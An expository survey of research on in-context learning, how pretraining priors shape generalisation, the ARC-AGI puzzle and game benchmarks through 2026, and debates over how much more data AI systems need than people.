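Xie and colleagues supported their theory by training networks on a small artificial collection of documents. The networks learned in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the documents. However, the theory assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the concept behind the examples occurred in it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian description to large models in practical settings, but researchers cannot inspect a large model's real prior, so they have to test the account indirectly.

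### Wrong labels and rare concepts

If examples mainly identify a task, a model should tolerate mistakes in them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave 16 examples to each of six language models, including GPT-3, and then replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Scores generally fell by no more than five percentage points, and the average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

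Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered some models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models therefore learned from the examples what kind of text to expect and which answers were available, but they mostly already had the rule connecting texts to answers.

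The Bayesian account explains the result for random labels. If the task is to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative, about eight of the 16 random labels will fit the ordinary meaning of the words and eight will fit the reverse. The evidence cancels out, so the learner relies on its prior, which favours the ordinary meaning. The account has more trouble with examples whose labels are all wrong, which should favour the reversed rule. In classification, one model still kept 92% of the benefit of having examples, while another's performance dropped by nearly 10%. A Bayesian learner would behave like the first model only if it thought reversed labels extremely unlikely. The tasks and labels were also familiar, so the experiment shows little about tasks defined only by the examples.

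The prior depends on how often concepts occur in the pretraining data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. Some of these models can sort photographs into categories given only the category names, which is called zero-shot recognition. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts from standard tests occurred in five pretraining collections, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that recognise or generate images.

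Performance rose linearly as the frequency of a concept in the training data grew exponentially. For example, if going from 100 pictures of a concept to 1,000 raised accuracy by eight points, the next eight points would take 10,000 pictures. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons, which the counts alone cannot rule out. But the pattern persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, and again when they used purely artificial training data. "Zero-shot" in these cases means that the user supplied no examples, although the concept had often appeared thousands of times in the training data.

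### New tasks of a familiar kind

A model can learn the general form that many tasks share, as well as choose among stored tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found the point at which this happened in a small transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, and the network had to predict a noisy weighted sum of eight numbers from up to 16 examples. The researchers varied the number of different lists used in pretraining.

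A case with one weight shows the two strategies they compared. Suppose that pretraining contained only the rules *y* = *x*, *y* = 2*x* and *y* = 5*x*, with some noise, and that the new examples follow *y* = 3*x*. A learner that chooses among the known rules settles on 2, the nearest, and further examples only make it more certain. A learner that expects any weight, with small ones more likely, makes an estimate that can move to 3:

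| Examples with *x* = 1 and *y* = 3 | Choosing among known rules | Allowing any weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner, doing as well as possible on the old tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards the second strategy. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data about the same tasks made the network better at new tasks only above this threshold. Below it, the extra data made the network better at choosing among the tasks it had already seen.

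A Bayesian learner with the pretraining tasks as its prior would never have made this change, because choosing among the old tasks is always the best strategy for pretraining data. The network's inductive bias must therefore have favoured the general rule. The threshold fell when training penalised large weights more strongly and rose for networks with more layers. However, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones, a condition that Baxter's theorem on learning from many tasks also requires.

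In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on sequences of points from either a straight line or a wave. Given a few points from a new line or wave, the network recognised which kind it was and predicted well, and having to choose between the two barely reduced its accuracy. They then gave it points from weighted sums of a line and a wave, which were not in its training data. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. The network also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the range that was common in training.

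In one experiment, a network trained on thousands of weight lists learned the whole family they came from. In the other, a network trained on lines and waves did not learn to add the two. Someone who knows both shapes might try adding them, but they would be relying on knowledge of addition that this network had no reason to acquire. The network had 9.5 million parameters and was not trained on text, so its failure does not show that a large language model would fail in the same way.

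Diversity has a similar effect on people. In a 2025 study, Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield trained transformers and 530 people to respond to a query in a sequence by following a rule. Varied training examples led both groups to apply the rule to new queries, while repeated examples led them to recall past answers from memory. A balanced mixture let them do both. Seeing varied examples early helped the people but not the transformers. The people already had a lifetime of experience following rules and instructions, whereas the transformers had to learn both to look for a rule and what the rule was from the training sequences alone.

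### A new language and a single problem

Some tasks require a model to acquire content that its pretraining almost entirely lacked. Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, has virtually no presence on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, known as MTOB, which asks a model to translate Kalamang using a few hundred pages of linguists' reference material. Their measure, chrF, compares short runs of letters in a translation with those in a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

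| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who learned from the same material | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a whole Kalamang grammar book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The Kalamang words and their meanings must have come from the input, but the model already had from pretraining a command of English and a knowledge of how languages differ and what translations look like. Seth Aycock and colleagues concluded in the same year that almost all the improvement from using the book came from its translated example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The book's several hundred pages are far more than a few examples, although they are tiny beside the text a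 model sees in pretraining.

A model can improve with much less outside information. In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already trained on a large amount of mathematics. They had it attempt one problem repeatedly and adjusted its weights to reward correct final answers. Its score on a test of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems.

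One answer to one problem cannot contain the methods for solving hundreds of others in different branches of mathematics. The training must have made the model more reliable at using methods it already had. Another experiment from 2025, *Spurious Rewards*, supports this reading. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a larger model of the same family at random, and its score on the same test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. The effect was largely absent in other families of models, so it depends on what a particular model learned in pretraining.

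### Outside the training distribution

If a task has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps its probability at zero however many examples support it. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may still be able to do the task by breaking it into steps it knows. In seven-digit addition, for example, a model can add 4,362,518 and 3,214,367 by adding the first six digits of each (436,251 + 321,436 = 757,687), multiplying the result by 10, and then adding the sum of the last digits (8 + 7 = 15) to get 7,576,885.

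Errors add up across steps. A chain of twenty steps, each with a 1% chance of error, can fail up to 20% of the time, and a single unfamiliar step can make the whole chain fail. Tong and colleagues saw this when they gave a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a plan that required seven-digit additions. The model did worse than when it answered directly. In these experiments the researchers wrote the plan, so they supplied some of the information needed for the new task.

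Models adapt more easily when a known task is described in an unfamiliar way. In another experiment, the examples used × to mean addition. Suppose that this symbol initially makes multiplication 1,000 times as likely as addition, and that each worked example multiplies the odds in favour of addition by ten. Three examples cancel the effect of the symbol, and five make addition 100 times as likely as multiplication. This works because repeating the symbol adds no further evidence for multiplication. When the examples switched between ×, / and −, each example could add a new misleading cue, and the model's confidence in the right digits kept jumping even with dozens of examples.

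The ability to combine known parts is itself something that models acquire or fail to acquire. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 language models made-up word endings. In one case the input defined "-il" as small, "-or" as big, "-um" as one and "-nak" as many, and then showed three of the four combinations:

| Meaning | Word | Form |
|---|---|---|
| small, one | gib | gib-il-um |
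| small, many | vok | vok-il-nak |
| big, one | zud | zud-or-um |
| big, many | wug | ? |

Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example, "big, one", gives "wug-or-um". Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three had no clear preference. Size did not explain the difference, since a model with 12 billion parameters copied and one with 1.7 billion combined the rules. The models all received the same information but had learned to use it differently. None could have memorised the answer, because the endings and their meanings changed with every input.

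Yang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through pretraining, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). At first the ending in the nearest example influenced the model's answer most. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the request for "many" became more influential. The model began to choose the correct form more often than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write it without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion. More training on ordinary text that contained definitions did not produce the ability in another model, and neither did a penalty on copying in a smaller one. Training on artificial documents that defined endings and then included requests for them did produce it. The models needed training in combining definitions, which ordinary text seems to provide only slowly.

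Models can also learn a new structure from their input without being able to use it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long list of words from a random walk across it. Inside the networks, words that were neighbours on the grid came to have similar representations. The researchers then gave the models examples of a simple rule, such as moving two places down, and asked them to apply it to another word. On a grid of 16 words, the open models tested answered about 40% of cases correctly. Some exceeded 75% when the input stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The strongest commercial models of the time, which write out long chains of reasoning, succeeded only some of the time.

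Transformers can sometimes handle data unlike any they were trained on. In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), a network received points along a curve shaped like a smiling mouth, which its training had not included, and produced new points along the same curve. The input points supplied the shape, so the network only needed to have learned how to produce more points like the ones it was given. This is easier than Yadlowsky's sums, where the network had to predict values at places the examples did not cover.

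*CL-bench* (2026) tests the same ability on realistic material. Its 1,899 tasks depend on new knowledge contained in 500 accompanying texts. In February 2026 the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Stronger models have appeared since, so this score is not an upper limit. These failures differ in kind from a wrong guess about "mirrok" or "grue", where the examples leave the answer open, because the texts supplied the knowledge that the tasks required.

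## Tests of learning efficiency on unfamiliar puzzles (2019 to 2026)

A test score does not show how much the learner knew beforehand. A language model and a person may do equally well after the same three examples, even though the model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In 2019 François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, proposed a measure of intelligence that accounts for prior knowledge, along with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Two harder sets followed, and by the end of 2026 AI systems had very high scores on all three.

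### Skill per unit of knowledge and experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" skill at any task they know in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into a program or by giving the program unlimited training data. In the extreme case, the program is only a table of situations and responses, and it handles a new situation by copying the response to the nearest stored one. With enough entries, the table could play any one video game well, but it would be useless at the next. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

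Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his measure divides the "generalisation difficulty" by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and its experience. It averages the results over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. If one system needs half as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, it counts as twice as intelligent.

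Generalisation difficulty is a number from 0 to 1, which Chollet defined by the lengths of computer programs. Let *S* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the examples. Then:

difficulty = (length of the shortest program that turns *S* into a full solution) / (length of the shortest full solution)

If the shortest full solution is 1,000 bits long and turning *S* into it takes 300 bits, the difficulty is 0.3. If *S* already handles the new cases, the difficulty is zero. A task is difficult when the simplest rule that fits the examples fails on later cases.

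Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, and Chollet accepted that a full count of a system's prior knowledge would usually be impractical. He advised researchers to compare only systems with similar priors, and to use tests whose designers list every prior they assume. He based his own list on the assumptions people are born with, which he wrote let them learn quickly. These assumptions also make people specialists. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest.

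### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The list includes the ideas that the world consists of objects that persist and affect each other by contact, that some things act towards goals, that small collections can be counted and compared, and that shapes have properties such as symmetry and an inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things.

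Each puzzle has about three worked examples, each a pair of input and output grids with up to 30 cells on a side and ten possible colours. The solver gets a new input and must produce an output grid of the right size with every cell correct. Chollet allowed three attempts, and later competitions allow two.

In one puzzle, every input contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them. In every output, the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. Someone who sees one object sliding into another finds the rule almost at once, but the examples do not prove it. If the blue shape were to the right of the red one in every example, "move right until something is in the way" would fit equally well, and a test with the blue shape on the left would separate the two rules. Most people would still choose correctly, because they share the designer's bias about how things move.

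A grid of the median size, nine cells by ten, can be filled in 10<sup>90</sup> ways, so guessing is hopeless. One output can therefore carry up to 300 bits of information, so three examples can rule out far more candidate rules than three tastings of oats could.

The original set had 400 puzzles for training and 600 for testing. Of the test puzzles, 200 were kept secret so that neither a program nor its developers could prepare for them. Chollet reported that three people with high IQs had solved every puzzle between them. A later study estimated that the average person would score about 60%.

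### From 20% to 91%

Competitions on the secret puzzles began in 2020, when the winning program solved about 20%. It searched through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand, and used almost no learning from data. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the worked examples of each new puzzle before the network answers.

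The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the businessman Mike Knoop, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the original set became ARC-AGI-1. The format stayed the same, but most of the new rules have several steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the final competition, whose results came out on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. By then ARC-AGI-1 was nearly saturated too, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

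These numbers reflect both better reasoning and more practice. Models that first write out a long chain of reasoning, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024, did far better on ARC-AGI-1 than language models that answer directly, which were still poor at it in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can also give a model practice by having it invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The winning system of 2025 also used artificial puzzles.

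The foundation believes the leading models had such practice, whether or not their makers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it does not show how much of the score they account for.

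### Small systems and the data they used

Some researchers have avoided the problem by giving up pretraining on outside data. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, goes furthest, training a new network from scratch for each puzzle on that puzzle's grids alone. It looks for the shortest description of those grids and takes the missing output from that description. ARC Prize reports scores of roughly 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. All the information beyond the puzzle came from the designers, through the network's structure and the preference for short descriptions. As with "grue", what counts as short depends on the language of the description, which here is the network.

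Two other systems of 2025 used small networks that work on an answer in repeated passes, refining it each time. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model both trained only on ARC puzzles. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, instead treated each grid as a picture and used a standard image network, which they called VARC. They compared the three:

| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
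|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | very few | the single puzzle | 20–34% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | ARC puzzles | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| VARC | 18 million | ARC puzzles, plus generated examples of the same rules | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| VARC, several networks voting | 73 million | the same | 60.4% | 11.1% |

VARC's last result on ARC-AGI-1 equals the average person's. VARC learned from the 400 training puzzles, which contain only about 1,300 worked examples. Hu and colleagues used another researcher's programs to add 1,000 more examples of each rule, about 400,000 in all. For each new puzzle, the network trained for about 70 seconds on its two to four examples and on altered copies of them, made by flipping or rotating the grids and exchanging colours.

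Hu and colleagues also tested how much the system relied on its earlier training on other puzzles and on its built-in assumptions about pictures. These assumptions include that position in the grid has two dimensions and that a rule stays the same when everything is twice as large. The full system scored 54.5%, compared with 26.4% without the training and 26.8% with the training but without the assumptions. Removing either one therefore lowered the score by about 28 points.

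Even the altered copies contain human knowledge, because treating a puzzle with its colours exchanged as another valid puzzle requires knowing that ARC's rules rarely depend on particular colours. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built in much more human knowledge. Their program has no neural network and finds rules by search, guided by pattern-matchers that represent Core Knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about the level of the leading entries of 2025, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch and got 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. He points out that every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so a system can learn the concepts in training and only has to combine them in the test.

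By December 2026, a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard for a system built on a pretrained language model of 176 billion parameters. The two systems differ in more than pretraining, so the gap between their scores does not isolate its effect. Still, small networks trained without outside data have done well on ARC-AGI-1, while the highest scores on ARC-AGI-2 have come from systems trained on a great deal of outside data.

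### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the worked examples with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing happens between moves, so speed does not matter. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

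The designers again allowed only Core Knowledge and excluded letters, numbers, pictures of things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game new. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 110 are secret and deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier sets.

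The score measures how economically a player learns. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the AI system needed, and squares the result:

- A system that needs 10 actions where a person needs 10 gets 100%.
- A system that needs 20 gets 25%.
- A system that needs 100 gets 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a system that matches people on four levels and fails the fifth scores 67%. The score counts only actions in the game, and a system can reason for any length of time between them.

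At first, the "typical person" was the second-best player on each level. The foundation found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that careful players could not reach, and that one poor level lowered the score for an otherwise excellent game. It changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, and raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the effect of these changes at about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

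The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation dropped any that fewer than two of them finished. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) completed every level. The baseline is a median that leaves out people who got stuck, so a system that matches it is doing better than the typical person tested.

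In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system that completed only the first level of each five-level game, in as few moves as people did, would have scored 6.7%, so the models were mostly either failing the easy first level or using far too many moves on it. Two newer models also stayed below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score scandalous for a model that was solving open problems in mathematics.

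### Astra, with and without its memory

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a different one. The difference lies in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, Astra's private reasoning disappears after each move, and it keeps only the notes it wrote. The other setup uses a "provider adapter", which keeps the private reasoning and compresses the record of a game when it grows too large.

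OpenAI had asked for this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. ARC Prize replied in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard setup gives every company's model the same conditions and all the information it needs, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups.

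In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University built software to help Opus 4.6 play, using a few public games as a guide. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concluded that such tools contain their designers' knowledge of particular games. The provider adapter, by contrast, contains nothing about any game and only prevents the model from losing what it has already worked out. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the 99.9% result more closely matches the conditions of the human tests.

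On the standard setup, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter in November. The adapter also raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

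With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that the leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

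Open systems show the same ability to a lesser degree. Frieder's agents use short runs of moves to test guesses about a game, and record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. The agents kept everything they learned about a new game in the model's input and notes. This resembles GPT-3's in-context learning, except that the model had to find its own examples.

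### What the count of actions leaves out

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they finished. ARC Prize notes that this fee mostly pays for people's time, and that the electricity equivalent of their brains' energy would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. People are cheaper by either comparison, which reflects a difference in computation. The finding about experience still holds, because Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn each game.

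The human baseline may also be easier to beat than it looks. Players earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took, and had at most 30 minutes. Some could probably have used fewer moves if the bonus had rewarded it. A modestly better baseline would not change the result much, though, because Astra's average was about half the human number.

The games also favour learners who think like people, because people designed them and the foundation revised or dropped any game that too few human testers could finish. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in an ordinary video game, adults took ten times as long to finish it, and a game that worked against human expectations in that way would never have passed the foundation's testing. Chollet had answered this objection in advance, arguing that a measure of intelligence must refer to some range of tasks and that the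 human range is the only one people can meaningfully study. His reply is sound, but it limits the claim that Astra learns quickly to games where human assumptions hold, because ARC-AGI-3 contains no others.

The remaining objection concerns what a learner has acquired before it starts a game. In April 2026 the foundation wrote that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge of the subject, whereas human reasoning does not. The experiments on people give little support to that contrast, since adults without school algebra or geometry failed to learn the Sudoku technique. Both people and models draw on background knowledge, and the results of 2026 suggest that a richer background made the models better at learning new games. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team with the best open entry in June attributed its gains mainly to better pretrained models and image input, and found that hand-made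 tools made performance worse.

Chollet also wrote in 2019 that a test built on Core Knowledge should not be used to compare systems with more extensive priors, because they start with an advantage. Astra was pretrained on a large share of the world's writing, including rules, reviews and program code for many games, so it has far more than Core Knowledge. Adults do too, though much less of theirs comes from text. The squared action score does not account for prior knowledge in Astra or in people. It supports the claim that Astra, after training that no person has had, needs no more experience of a new game than a person does. Calculating intelligence in Chollet's sense would also require the total of priors and experience in his denominator, which nobody has measured for Astra or the people it played against.

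## How much more data networks need than people (2019 to 2026)

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts a player's moves in a new game but leaves out what the player learned beforehand. In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimated how much language people and AI models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. A leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 times the person's total at 10 trillion tokens and a million times at 200 trillion.

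### Words, miles and games

Patel compares physical skills in the same way. Samuel Knoche, who thinks most such comparisons are unfair, gives further figures for driving and for the video game StarCraft II in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*:

| Skill | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million words by adulthood | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
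| Driving | about 20 hours of practice | 200 million driverless miles (Waymo), 10 billion supervised miles (Tesla) |
| Operating a robot arm by remote control | a few hours | millions of hours of demonstrations, still too few for complex, open-ended work |
| StarCraft II at a high level | well under a year | 18 years of recorded human games, then 13,300 years of play against itself |

Patel estimates that self-driving systems need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience as a teenager learning to drive, even counting the teenager's 16 years in the physical world. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles take only about 70 times as long, though its software has also driven billions of miles in simulation. Neither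 company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, had gone further in November 2025. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and goes on to have the better career. His claim is about robust generalisation as well as the amount of data. It has held up only in part, because within a year GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn most levels of ARC-AGI-3's games.

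### What a genome can hold

Patel rejects the common reply that evolution has already done people's pretraining, arguing that the genome is too small. It has about three billion letters, and only 1–2% of them code for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. He counts the genome as three gigabytes, but each letter is one of four and so needs only two bits. The total is therefore about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument.

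The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had done a similar calculation for the brain in 2019. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections. It takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a complete wiring list would need at least 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, about 600,000 times fewer. Zador concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, not the wiring itself. Unlike Patel, he took this to mean that rules small enough to fit in a genome can evidently supply a great deal of skill before much learning has happened, since spiders are born ready to hunt and a colt can walk within hours of birth.

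Both of them can be right, because a short rule can replace a lot of data. Suppose a network detects edges at 64 × 64 positions in an image, with nine weights at each position. With no built-in assumption, it must learn 36,864 weights. The rule "use the same nine weights everywhere" takes one line of code and reduces that number to nine.

Facts do not compress this way. Knoche estimates that a token of text carries about four bits of information. At that rate, the whole genome can hold as much information as 1.5 billion tokens, while the largest open training collections have about 40 trillion. English vocabulary and traffic law are also much too recent to be in the genome.

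Sutskever also argues that evolution may have given people an excellent prior for vision and movement, but probably not for mathematics or programming, which are recent. He infers that people learn these well because of some more fundamental principle of learning rather than a complicated prior. This assumes that people do not learn mathematics by reusing much older abilities. Their success also depends on schooling, as the Sudoku experiment suggested.

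Another possibility is Patel's view that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime. Knoche gives curiosity as an example of such a goal. Programs that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test, including games where earlier programs had failed because rewards were rare. Such a drive could be simple enough for a genome to encode, though Knoche expects that other human drives are more intricate and would take a lot of resources to recreate.

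### How much a child sees

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had delivered 57 times as much data as a large text collection contained. Knoche recalculated the figure for a 12-year-old:

1. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second, not the 80 that LeCun assumed.
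2. Each eye has about a million fibres, but the two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds only about 20%. Together they deliver 12 million bits a second.
3. Over 200 million waking seconds, that makes 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.
4. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, a fifteenth as much.

By this count, the child has had more data than the model. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) objects that the raw rate is meaningless because most of what people see is predictable, as when someone sits in a room and looks at a screen. Computer vision systems can represent an image with the equivalent of only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A person who took in one new image a second, at 300 tokens each, would have taken in about 110 billion tokens by age 18. This falls within Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of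 billions for all the senses together.

The senses therefore supply 15 times more data than the same 40 trillion tokens of text by Knoche's count, and about 350 times less by the other. The two counts differ mainly in how much of the sensory stream they treat as repetition, which nobody has measured well.

Evidence from people who lack a sense avoids this problem. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people who are deafblind or blind from birth are about as capable as others, except where the missing sense matters directly. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Catapulting*, however, reports that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks, though their ability to reason about new problems is often normal.

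These cases show that general intelligence does not require a huge quantity of sensory data. They do not show whether sight helps sighted children learn faster, or why a smaller amount of data is enough. A well-suited prior or a better learning procedure could explain the latter. Byrnes also points out that many leading models train on pictures as well as text, so a fair comparison would have to count the models' pictures too.

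### Childhood before the first driving lesson

Knoche argues that a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons follow roughly two decades of pretraining. A new driver can already recognise cars, judge distances and guess what a pedestrian will do. Dubey and colleagues used altered video games to show how heavily adults rely on such knowledge. On Knoche's view, sample efficiency has no definite meaning unless we state what the learner already knows. The same kind of network can need an enormous amount of data when it starts from random weights, but only one example after pretraining. A leading language model will often pick up a new notation after seeing it once.

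Byrnes accepted that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, and proposed a comparison he thinks is fair. Any general learning method that exists today would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He argues that no known method would then drive as well as a person. If one did, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

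Knoche answered that the computer in the car is part of the obstacle. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters in a compact format. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which is more than 4,000 times that number. He gave about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Two years is far more than 30 hours of lessons but far less than a childhood, so if he is right, the remaining gap in driving is small. He also conceded that researchers still lack some ideas for building a model of the world that a system can keep learning from.

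Nobody has run either experiment. The lack of a system like the one Byrnes describes is some evidence for his view, but weaker evidence than a failed attempt, because companies that want a working self-driving car have had little reason to first give a system the equivalent of an 18-year childhood.

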